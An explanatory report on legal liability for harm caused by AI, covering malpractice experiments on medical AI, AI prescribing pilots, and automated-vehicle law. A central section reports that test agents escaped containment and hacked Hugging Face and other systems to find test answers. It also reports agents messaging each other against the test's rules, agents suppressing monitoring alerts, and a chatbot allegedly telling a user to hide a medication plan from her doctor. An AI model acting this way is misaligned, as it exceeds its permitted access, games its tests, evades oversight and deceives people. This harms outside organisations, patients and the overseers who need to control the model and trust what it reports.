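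The participants in these experiments read a short text and answered without hearing expert witnesses or discussing the case. Every story involved a real abnormality. A radiologist who correctly dismisses false alarms does not face a jury for doing so, so the results show only how participants judge a doctor after a mistake, not how good the doctor's judgment is overall.

Experiments on treatment advice have found a milder effect. Some legal scholars had expected doctors to stick to standard care and use AI only to confirm it, because doctors are usually sued for departing from the standard. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested this on 2,000 American adults, and *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test in the United States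 and Germany. In the scenario, a hospital's AI recommends a chemotherapy dose for a woman with ovarian cancer, the doctor accepts or rejects it, and the patient is harmed. Participants rated how reasonable the decision was from 1 to 7.

In the new study, 1,202 Americans gave the doctor an average score of 5.45 for accepting a standard dose that the AI recommended and 4.74 for rejecting it. When the AI recommended a non-standard dose, the scores were 5.16 for accepting it and 5.03 for rejecting it, which is no real difference. A group of 248 German doctors also rated accepting standard advice above rejecting it. Their views matter because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. Following the AI therefore looks safer than the older theory predicted, at least where the hospital already uses the system routinely.

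### The double bind

Doctors are still responsible for their decisions when they follow bad advice from software, and when they reject good advice they have to explain the recorded warning. In *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025), a study based on interviews with ten doctors, one said that as the prescriber "it's still 100% on me". Another worried that having to document whether they had accepted or rejected the AI's recommendation could affect their liability. In Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025), Johns Hopkins professor Christopher Myers calls the burden of judging when to trust the software "almost superhuman".

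The experiments suggest that agreeing with the software leaves a doctor's legal risk roughly what it would have been without it, while rejecting the software when it is right raises that risk sharply. A cautious doctor will therefore tend to act on alerts, including ones that are probably false, and order more scans. The patient bears the anxiety and part of the cost. Hospitals could reduce this pressure on doctors by recording an AI tool's error rates and making them available if a case goes to court.

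Juries may also shift blame onto people because software can't be held legally responsible. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), 199 American mock jurors divided fault for harm involving generative AI between the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system itself. A third of them gave the AI some of the blame. When the researchers explained that an AI system is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again, the AI's share often went to the victim and the user. A judge might avoid this by telling jurors at the start who can be held responsible.

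In November 2026 the American Medical Association, the largest US doctors' group, called for laws to protect doctors from liability when an AI product injures a patient even though they used it as intended. Bettelheim's *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (2026) reports that the association also wants hospitals and insurers held responsible for harmful errors by products they require doctors to use. The second request is reasonable, since a doctor who can't refuse a tool or see its inputs has little control over it. The first is harder to reconcile with the policy the association adopted in June, which insists that AI should assist doctors and remain under their oversight, because that oversight protects patients less if nobody is liable for doing it badly. Some legislators also want to shield developers whose tools professionals use, and if both protections became law, patients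 might have nobody to sue.

### When no clinician is checking

Utah became the first state to let an AI chatbot renew prescriptions without a doctor, through a pilot with a company called Doctronic, according to *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026). The state's medical board wanted the pilot halted. State officials had waived the rules that prevent AI from handling prescriptions, and the FDA signalled that it didn't plan to intervene, the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported.

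By October the state had four such pilots, and two large health systems had signed on (Bruce, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, 2026). One pilot lets AI issue first-time prescriptions for acne, but a doctor must review every case, according to WBAP's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026). If an acne patient is harmed, the reviewing doctor is an obvious defendant. If an automatic renewal harms a patient, the company can't argue that it warned a doctor who should have caught the error, because no doctor approved the renewal.

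People who ask a general chatbot for medical advice are in a similar position. A Florida man's lawsuit accuses OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026). In another suit, the parents of a 31-year-old Seattle software engineer allege that she died after following ChatGPT's plan for coming off her epilepsy medication. They say the chatbot told her to hide the plan from her doctor and to continue after she had seizures, according to the Israeli news site ynet (2026). OpenAI replied that newer versions are better at recognising urgent situations. If the parents can prove their account, OpenAI will find it hard to blame a doctor for failing to step in.

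## AI agents that broke into other companies' systems

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Unlike people who follow ChatGPT's medical advice, Hugging Face had not chosen to use the AI involved, and nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to access its servers.

### A test that reached another company

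OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. The models had weaker safeguards than its public products. OpenAI meant to keep them off the internet, but they gained access and began searching other companies' systems for the answers to the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the main cause was a research model that it had never intended to release.

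About 700 agents took part in the attack, which lasted roughly two and a half days, according to the complaint California later filed against OpenAI. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the agents reached five customer datasets, by Hugging Face's count. The break-in did not improve the agents' scores on the test.

Hugging Face's security software detected the intrusion before OpenAI knew of it, and Hugging Face reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, mentions a log of more than 17,000 events. OpenAI says that its own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, that it made the connection with Hugging Face on 20 July, and that it notified the company and went public on 21 July. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI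 agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports instead that OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face. In both accounts, OpenAI took more than a week to find out that its agents had hacked another company.

OpenAI had missed earlier signs. In late May one team saw agents reaching the internet and leaving messages for each other, though the test allowed neither. On 5 July, after heavy agent activity knocked out an internal service, OpenAI's security staff closed some of the gaps and the tests resumed. The leaders handling that incident did not realise what the agents' messages meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reported that the agents had entered other outside systems.

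Other companies soon made similar admissions. On 30 July Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said three of them had entered the systems of real organisations during security tests (Sinkewicz, *Anthropic says AI models accessed systems of 3 real organizations during testing*, 2026). In August Meta said one of its models had hacked another company, and blamed a mistake in how the testers had set up the exercise (Free Press Journal, *Meta AI Says Its Model Also Hacked Into Another Firm's Systems*). Google made a similar disclosure by late September. In October Anthropic added that its agents had meddled with government websites during tests (Moon, *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*, 2026).

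### Why a test matters to the law on supervision

The agents had not been deployed to do real work for anyone, and nobody had to approve each step. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has told Congress that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026). So nobody was in the position of Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver in Tempe, whom a camera in Uber's car had recorded looking away from the road.

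That is also why the case is the leading legal test. Tesla could point to a careless driver, Airbus to three pilots, and a maker of medical software to the doctor who signed the report. OpenAI built and ran the agents and was responsible for monitoring them, so it has nobody else to blame. The remaining question is whether the law holds a company responsible for a harmful act that no person there chose. The evidence is unusually good, because OpenAI published a technical report, and METR and the research group Redwood Research published their own investigation of how the models behaved.

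The same problem would arise, with more defendants, if a business used an agent it bought from a developer. If the courts can't find anyone responsible here, they will struggle even more in that case.

### Why prosecutors have not charged anyone

As of early December 2026, prosecutors do not appear to have charged anyone over these incidents. The FBI had not announced an investigation as of late September, according to the Associated Press' *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026).

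The obvious charge would be under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, which requires the defendant to have entered a computer without permission knowingly or intentionally. CyberScoop's *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (2026) explains that the Justice Department also expects its prosecutors to prove that the defendant was aware, at the time, of the facts that made the access unauthorised. Recklessness is not enough, because the Act applies that standard only to damage caused after an intentional break-in. An OpenAI employee who did what the agents did would almost certainly face charges, but no employee did it or asked an agent to.

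Leonard Bailey, a former head of the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, told CyberScoop that he "would not be looking at a CFAA charge as the statute exists today". He also doubted that rewriting the Act for AI would help much, since hacking laws are supposed to apply the same way to every technology.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, argued the opposite at a Senate hearing in late September. He said that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in any of the long reports on the incident would make it read like an indictment that included the defendant's confession.

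Ohm is right about the conduct. One agent's recorded reasoning about Hugging Face included the line "This is arguably unauthorized", and an employee who wrote that and carried on would have given prosecutors evidence of the mental state they need to prove. OpenAI would then be guilty too, under the federal rule that makes a company answerable for its employees' crimes. But replacing "agent" with "employee" skips the legal difficulty, which is that a company acquires a guilty mind from a person who works for it, and an agent is not a person. Ohm's argument for changing the law is strong, but his argument for prosecuting OpenAI under current law is much weaker.

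Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, looks for the guilty mind among the company's staff instead. He argues that only the first company whose agents broke into another company's systems could say it had not known they might. After a second, third or fourth incident, he thinks, letting it happen again is "at a minimum knowing".

California's dog case, *Knoller*, partly supports him, since the earlier incidents helped to prove what the owner knew. But awareness of the danger was enough in *Knoller*, while the hacking statute requires the access itself to be knowing or intentional. A developer that keeps testing after several escapes knows that another could happen. Under the Model Penal Code, that would be recklessness unless another escape was practically certain. OpenAI told California's investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Whether that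 made another escape practically certain depends on how many tests it ran, and the figure does not show that anyone expected a break-in at any particular company.

Kajunju's argument is also weaker for the Hugging Face attack than for any later incident. OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, a public store of software packages, in May, but that came to light only after July. What OpenAI knew in early July was spread across different teams. American courts have sometimes combined what several employees knew, but they are much more reluctant to find that a company intended something none of its employees intended.

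OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google can hardly claim to be surprised by another incident. OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" in its August account, and the other three have each had an incident of their own. Repeated incidents may not make a careless company guilty of hacking, but they make it much harder to defend a civil claim, where a foreseeable risk is enough.

Senior officials have shown little interest in testing the criminal law. Kash Patel, the FBI's director, told Congress in September that the bureau needed to go after people who created rogue models "with the intention to commit a criminal act". Todd Blanche, the attorney general, said that the Justice Department would investigate anyone associated with AI who broke criminal law, which leaves open whether OpenAI did. Patel's standard would cover someone like Michael Coscia, who ordered software to place decoy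 orders, but not a developer that ran a test carelessly.

### The claim Hugging Face could bring

Jack Nelson, deputy general counsel of the software company Ivanti, told the Associated Press that the models were like a tiger in an unlocked cage. He argued that the tiger's owner did not intend the harm but knew it could happen, and so is responsible for leaving the cage unlocked. Nelson was not sure the comparison fully fit. In most American states, the owner of a real tiger would be strictly liable for the harm it caused, but courts have not extended that rule to software.

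An ordinary negligence claim does not depend on the comparison to a tiger. The standard is reasonable care, and OpenAI has admitted that it ran hacking tests with reduced safeguards and resumed them after a security incident. OpenAI could defend reducing the models' own safeguards, because nobody can measure how well a model hacks without letting it try, and the public benefits from knowing. But a reasonable laboratory that reduced those safeguards would have strengthened the containment around the test.

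A negligence claim could fail because American courts often refuse to award damages for purely financial losses between strangers, where nobody was hurt and no property was damaged. In 2019 California's supreme court applied that rule to businesses that had lost customers because of a gas leak. Much of what Hugging Face lost was probably staff time and the cost of rebuilding its systems, so a judge might apply the rule there too. The federal hacking law allows victims to sue, but it excludes claims about negligently designed software.

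Hugging Face has not joined either of the two main lawsuits over the attack, which seek to change how OpenAI behaves.

### The suit under California's hacking law

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York non-profit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September 2026, alleging a breach of California's hacking law, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act. The suit appears to be the first public case that seeks to hold a developer liable for its rogue AI systems (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

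LASST brought the claim under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which lets people sue over unlawful or unfair business practices. A private group can therefore rely on a criminal statute without waiting for a prosecutor, and it only has to prove its case on the balance of probabilities. It must still prove each element of the hacking law, including knowledge.

LASST alleges knowledge in two ways, according to *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026). First, it alleges that the agents "knowingly" entered Hugging Face's systems. This faces the same objection as Ohm's argument unless a court treats an agent's reasoning as the company's. Second, it alleges that employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness".

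The US Supreme Court said in 2011 that wilful blindness requires both a belief that a fact is highly probable and deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. OpenAI's conduct on 5 July looks more like an incomplete investigation than a refusal to investigate.

The stronger evidence is how OpenAI set up the test. LASST says that the company ran it without the classifiers, or automatic filters, that normally stop high-risk hacking, and gave agents tasks they could not solve as intended. OpenAI's own figures support the second claim. None of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other during the incident. An agent that keeps working on an impossible task, with few filters, is likely to look for ways to cheat. This is strong evidence that the danger was foreseeable, but it does not prove that anyone at OpenAI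 knew about Hugging Face.

LASST's better claim is probably that the practice was unfair, which does not require proof of knowledge. LASST argues that OpenAI leaves other people to bear the consequences of its unsafe decisions. California law already bars defendants from avoiding liability by arguing that an AI acted on its own, so OpenAI would have to defend its own choices.

LASST must first show that it is entitled to sue. A private claimant under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property, and LASST says it diverted staff and money to deal with the hack. California's supreme court accepted that kind of loss from organisations in 2023, provided that they did not spend the money merely to prepare a lawsuit. LASST may have difficulty meeting that condition because it was founded to bring cases about dangerous technology.

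The group is seeking an injunction but not damages. One part would bar OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" other people's computers without authorisation. If a judge granted only that part, OpenAI could argue after the next escape that it had not acted knowingly. An order requiring particular safeguards would be more useful, because a court could check whether OpenAI had installed them. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

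### The Attorney General's suit

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC on 16 November 2026. As a public official, he does not have to show that he lost money, and he relies less on hacking law.

| | LASST | Attorney General |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Filed | 29 September 2026 | 16 November 2026 |
| Main claims | Breach of the state hacking law; unfair business practices | Public nuisance; unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices |
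| What the claimant wants | An injunction | An injunction, an end to the nuisance, penalties of $2,500 per violation by each defendant, restitution and surrender of profits |
| OpenAI's reply | The suit is "completely without merit" | The suit singles out OpenAI over a problem at every major lab |

A public nuisance is an interference with rights that a whole community shares, such as a polluted river. A state can ask a judge to stop one without proving that anyone meant to cause it. The Hugging Face attack is hard to fit into such a claim because it had one main victim and ended within days, so Bonta presents it as part of a continuing danger. Besides RubyGems, the complaint lists incidents at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, and on Australian government websites. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI has warned dozens of other organisations that its agents entered their systems, and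 that some agents reached employee records with names, birth dates and addresses.

Bonta also cites OpenAI's October report that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). That report may help his case more than the hack does, because a judge can order a company to end a danger only if the danger still exists.

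Bonta's complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and says that OpenAI "knowingly" developed advanced models without adequate safeguards. He probably chose the word "knowingly" deliberately. In 2017 a California appeal court largely upheld a nuisance judgment against makers of lead paint because they had promoted it for use in homes while knowing that it was dangerous. Bonta does not have to prove that OpenAI knew its agents would enter Hugging Face's systems. It may be enough to prove that OpenAI knew its tests were hazardous, and Kajunju's argument about repeated incidents is much better suited to proving that.

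The fraud claim concerns what OpenAI told the public. According to Xinhua, OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but had publicly disclosed only 27. In California a business practice can be "fraudulent" if it is likely to deceive the public, even if nobody intended it to. The state's case against Tesla over the name Autopilot was similar in this respect. OpenAI could say that it never promised to publish every incident, or that the rest were minor, so Bonta will have to connect the undisclosed incidents to specific assurances about safety.

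The way the court counts violations will matter a great deal. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalty would be trivial:

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

But courts can count the misleading messages instead. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants, calculated mostly by counting individual communications. If Bonta can show that OpenAI misled its users about safety, the penalties could cost the company far more than the hacking did.

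OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major lab has identified. He pointed to the reports OpenAI has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July. Industry practice is relevant evidence of what a reasonable company would do, but it is rarely a complete defence. The argument also works against OpenAI, because the more common a problem is, the harder it is to say that nobody could have foreseen it.

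Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. He says it answered his subpoenas with blog posts, public information and a few dozen redacted messages. Like the police in Tempe, he depends on the company for most of the evidence.

### Other states and Congress

In August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records of the breach, including notes an agent had left itself about escaping its controls (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). Those notes could be evidence of how the agents behaved, much as the chat messages were in the Boeing case, but they are not evidence of what any employee was thinking.

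The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* misleadingly describes an experimental model as "released" by OpenAI in July. The model was for internal research and customers never had access to it, which matters for states relying on consumer protection law. Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, has subpoenaed OpenAI to find out whether its safety controls violated that state's consumer law, according to Kanchwala's *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*. Since nobody had bought the model, the states will probably have to focus on OpenAI's promises about safety or on the harm to people whose data the agents reached.

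Florida has gone furthest, asking a court in September to temporarily stop OpenAI from developing its technology further. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry and called the decisions of OpenAI's leaders "reckless" (Kapko, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, 2026). If he means recklessness in the legal sense, the federal hacking law does not punish it.

### The federal government's position on developers

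The Trump administration has said it prefers lawsuits to new rules. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, told Congress in September that the best way to guarantee safety was for creators to be "liable for what they build and generate". He also said that AI companies were asking for an exemption from liability and that he opposed it.

*Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a warning from Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, that an AI agent might do something that would put a person on trial "and yet no one could be liable under current law". His warning looks right for criminal law in a first incident. It is too pessimistic for civil law, at least where a state can sue, but a private victim with only financial losses might well go uncompensated. Members of Congress have proposed bills to close the gap.

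The White House's new Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, told developers on 9 October to report incidents with their models and repair any harm. It said it would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". Anthropic's disclosures prompted the demand. A State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) said one of the company's test models had submitted visa applications. Anthropic's models had also sent a fake tip to the police.

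The task force's demand is not a law, and the task force did not announce a penalty for ignoring it. But if a company does report and deliberately leaves out something important, prosecutors could bring the kind of charge they brought against Boeing and Cruise. They would need to prove only what an employee knew about the report.

Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, refuses to treat agents as independent actors. He warned in September that the people operating the tools are accountable for "rogue" AI, according to Bolt's *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI* (2026). The FTC doesn't need to prove that a company intended an unfair practice, so this approach avoids the hacking law's intent requirement. The Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers* reported in October that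 the agency planned to seek information and testimony from executives at leading developers.

Ferguson had been more sympathetic to developers two years earlier. Zweifel-Keegan recalls in *A view from DC* that Ferguson dissented when the FTC penalised Rytr, whose AI writing tool could generate fake customer reviews. Ferguson argued that the agency should not punish a developer because other people might use a general tool to deceive. The two positions are compatible, because in the Hugging Face case there was no dishonest customer between the developer and the harm. They would be harder to reconcile if a customer's ordinary instruction led an agent to hack someone. The FTC also usually cannot fine a company for a first unfair practice unless the company has broken a specific rule or an earlier order.

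In November the task force softened its approach and urged federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for developers that report critical incidents, according to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item from Emergent, a company that sells AI software. Denmark offered its air traffic controllers a similar deal, and their reports rose sharply. But a promise from federal agencies would not bind Bonta or LASST, so a developer's report to those agencies about an escape could still become evidence in a California lawsuit.

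## Laws and proposals that name the responsible party in advance

In the Californian suits against OpenAI, the plaintiffs ask judges to decide, after the harm, who is liable for a machine that nobody was controlling. A legislature can settle that question beforehand. Britain has done this most fully, though only for cars, in the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, which follows a four-year review by the Law Commission and its Scottish counterpart.

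### When the person in the driving seat stops being the driver

Under Part 1 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a car travels "autonomously" only if its own equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring the car or the road "with a view to immediate intervention". If a car needs someone to watch the road, that person is the driver and has a driver's full liability. If it doesn't, and the government has authorised it, the person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge" whenever the self-driving feature is on. A user-in-charge commits no offence through the way the car drives, even if it kills someone.

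Under the Act, the car can issue a transition demand, which requires the person to take over. The government must set rules to ensure that the person can notice the demand and has enough time to respond, and that the car drives safely in the meantime. If the person hasn't taken control when the time runs out, the immunity ends. But the car must also be able to cope safely with a person who doesn't respond, and the person is still immune if the offence results from the car's failure to do so.

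The immunity can also continue after the automated part of the journey ends. If the car hands back control in a dangerous position it created, the person isn't guilty of the resulting offence unless their own driving then falls below the standard of a careful and competent driver.

Users-in-charge must still be qualified and fit to drive, stay awake and in the driving seat, and not use a mobile phone, according to the Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* (2024). They must also check the insurance, the load and the children's seatbelts. Anyone who sets off in a self-driving car that is obviously in a dangerous state commits a new offence, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment if someone dies as a result. The immunity doesn't cover people who tamper with a car to make it drive itself where it isn't authorised to.

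This law would not have protected Rafaela Vasquez, because Uber employed her to watch the road, or George McGee, because Autopilot required him to supervise it. The Act prevents the moral crumple zones that Elish described, but only for cars that need no supervisor. A similar law for AI agents would protect the users of agents that can safely work alone, but it would not change the liability of anyone who has to approve or monitor an agent's work.

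### Who takes over the responsibility

Every authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", normally the company behind the technology, which is responsible for how the car drives. The government must keep a public register of these companies and set rules to ensure they are competent and financially sound. If a car can travel with no responsible person inside, a licensed operator must also oversee the journey.

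If the company's car drives dangerously, the government can fine the company, order it to change its practices or pay redress, and suspend the car's authorisation, but the company doesn't inherit the driver's criminal liability. The victims claim from the car's insurer under a 2018 law, as the legal background to the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* explains, and the insurer can then pursue the manufacturer. Unlike Naibel Benavides Leon's family, who waited more than six years for a verdict, these victims don't have to prove that the software was defective.

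### Withholding safety information

The regulator will depend on what companies tell it, as the FAA depended on Boeing. The Department for Transport notes that the Law Commissions found gaps in existing offences such as fraud and corporate manslaughter. Under the new Act, a company commits an offence if it gives the government false or misleading safety information, or fails to provide safety information that the rules require. Prosecutors don't have to prove intent to deceive, but the company has a defence if it proves that it took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence. An individual can go to prison for up to five years.

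The maximum rises to 14 years if accurate information would have revealed a heightened risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident, and such an incident then kills or seriously injures someone. Prosecutors don't have to show that an honest report would have prevented the accident, the question on which the Justice Department and Judge O'Connor disagreed in the Boeing case. The company has a defence to the heavier offence if it proves that its failure no longer had a significant effect on the risk.

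The government can also require each company to nominate a person, with that person's consent, to be responsible for the information. If the company commits one of these offences, the nominated person is also guilty unless they prove due diligence. Any senior manager who consented to the offence or connived in it is guilty too. The British rule makes it easier to identify a responsible individual than it was at Boeing. But a company could nominate a compliance officer with little power over engineers, and that officer would then take the blame for failures they could do little to prevent.

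The Act partly addresses the worry that prosecutions make people less candid. If officials compel someone to answer questions, prosecutors generally can't use the answers against that person, except in cases about false or withheld information. Separate inspectors will investigate accidents without assigning blame.

Little of this is in force. The scheme for licensing driverless passenger services began in May 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* (2026), but the government can't authorise any car until Parliament approves a statement of safety principles. *Automated vehicles* (2026), the government's consultation on a draft statement, proposed that self-driving cars should match a careful and competent human driver, a higher standard than the average driver meets. The law firm CMS expects the full Act to apply from the second half of 2027, so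 nobody can use the immunity yet. London's first robotaxis, which Wayve runs with Uber, still have a driver because their ordinary private hire licences require one, according to Popa's *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (2026).

The next part to take effect is a ban on misleading marketing. From 7 January 2027, companies can't use words such as "self-driving", "autonomous" or "driverless" to sell a car to British consumers unless the government has formally recognised that the car can drive itself. Tesla will presumably have to rename Full Self-Driving in Britain, even though the name now includes "(Supervised)".

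### How Germany and France divide the blame

Under Germany's Road Traffic Act, amended in 2017 and published online by Haufe, someone who switches on a highly or fully automated driving system is still the driver, even while the system is driving. They may look away from the road and the controls but must stay alert enough to take over. According to a research paper for the Bundestag, the German parliament, looking away in a car with only driver assistance can still be negligent. The car's keeper is strictly liable for injuries, whether a person or the system was driving.

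Under a rule France adopted in 2021, the manufacturer or its representative is criminally liable while the automated system is on, according to a summary by the French Ministry of Ecology. The Automobile Club's *Véhicules autonomes* explains that a manufacturer at fault can be guilty of unintentional killing or injury. Since ordinary negligence is enough to convict a company in France, a badly designed system could lead to a conviction like Airbus's.

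| | The person in the driving seat | Who answers for the driving | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Britain | Immune from driving offences, but must take over when asked | An authorised company, through regulatory penalties; an insurer pays victims | Expected in the second half of 2027 |
| Germany | Still the driver, but may look away | The driver if careless; the keeper regardless of fault | In force since 2017 |
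| France | Not liable while the system works as intended, but must take over when asked | The manufacturer, including in criminal law | Adopted in 2021 |

### California's ban on blaming the machine

These laws cover only cars. Section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, in force since January 2026, covers AI of every kind but does much less. It bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the claimant from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, according to the text in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46*. In her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, mentioned cases in which AI had coaxed children into harming themselves.

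Legislators amended the bill in September 2025 to make clear that a defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and can still argue that someone else was at fault. If a company's AI agent deletes a customer's records, the company can't defend itself by saying that the agent acted on its own, but it can argue that nobody could have foreseen the deletion or that the customer's own administrator approved it.

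The foreseeability argument is close to the banned one, because a defendant can call almost any surprising decision by an agent unforeseeable. Judges could prevent this by asking only whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, as they usually do in negligence cases. The suits against OpenAI may show how strictly judges will apply the section.

The Mondaq commentary *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense* calls the state's ban on that defense "narrow but targeted". The ban creates no new duty, and claimants must still prove the rest of their case. It also does little for supervisors, because they are users of AI and can't blame the agent either, while the developer can still ask a jury to assign most of the fault to the supervisor. The ban applies only to civil cases.

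### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 law that left it unclear whether software was a product. The directive covers software, whether it runs on a device or online, and treats the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer. Free open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it commercially.

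Victims don't have to prove negligence, but they must prove a defect, damage and a causal link. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both, provided the victim shows that what is to be presumed is likely. The company can then try to prove otherwise. The Law Commission's hypothetical family, whose household robot injured a baby for reasons nobody could discover, would have a much better chance under these rules.

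The directive is also more generous to victims than Florida law when a supervisor was careless. If a defect and another person's mistake together caused the harm, the manufacturer owes the victim full compensation and has to pursue the other person itself. A European court could not have cut the Benavides family's claim against Tesla by two-thirds because of McGee's mistake. However, a careless driver who sued over his own injuries could still lose some or all of his compensation.

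Only individuals can claim under the directive, which covers death, injury and damage to private property or data. A company in Hugging Face's position would have to rely on ordinary national law. Claimants generally can't enforce a directive against a private company, so victims depend on each member state writing the rules into its own law. The European Commission proposed a second directive to make negligence claims about AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

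### Duties to supervise AI in Europe

The EU's AI Act regulates human supervision of systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or help diagnose patients. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that supervisors can understand their limits, override or stop them, and remain aware of the tendency to trust a machine too much. Article 26 requires deployers to assign supervision to people with the competence, training and authority to do it.

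These duties were originally due to begin on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems. During 2026 the European Parliament and the member states' governments backed a delay until 2 December 2027, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

A breach can lead to a fine, and it may also help a victim in court. Under the Product Liability Directive, a court must presume that a product is defective if the product violates a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. A developer could therefore find it harder to blame supervisors for not stopping its system if it gave them no practical way to stop it. But an agent that writes code or books travel will often fall outside the high-risk categories, and then neither article applies.

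### Bills in Congress

The American bills differ mainly in whom they would hold liable. The AI LEAD Act, which senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would place liability mainly on developers. The section-by-section summary in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* lists defective design and failure to warn among the claims the bill would allow in federal court. A deployer would be liable as a developer only if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. It could also be held liable in place of a developer that was insolvent or beyond the court's reach. Victims, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General could sue.

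The bill would also make contract terms unenforceable if they unreasonably limited liability for harm by AI. HeartWise escaped a negligence claim because its licence left diagnosis to the clinic, and it might have lost that protection under the bill. But the bill contains little about deployers that supervise an unmodified agent badly. Victims would have to sue those deployers under state law, which the bill leaves in place except where the two conflict.

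Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, from June 2025, would protect developers instead. A developer that published specified technical information about its system would be immune from many civil claims when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, used the system to serve a client. The immunity would not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct. The proposal resembles the learned intermediary rule, but it would go beyond warnings and leave the professional to answer for errors in the software. This approach makes sense if professionals can spot such errors, but the Épinal and Panama overdoses suggest that they can miss them for months.

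Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would impose liability even on parties that took reasonable care. Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte have also proposed the FRONTIER Act, which would require transparency reports, incident reports and independent audits.

Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act covers agents that shop and manage accounts for consumers. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, it would require providers to register with the FTC, keep auditable records and exercise the care of an ordinarily prudent person. Yet the bill doesn't settle who would bear the loss if an agent went beyond its instructions. If a user asked for "a good hotel in New York" and the agent chose one that cost far more than expected, the user, the hotel and the provider would still have to argue over who pays.

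None of these bills has become law, and neither has the AI Agent Accountability Act, which Hawley proposed with Senator Chris Murphy. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse and need to be reintroduced, and Durbin is retiring from the Senate.

### Making developers pay regardless of care

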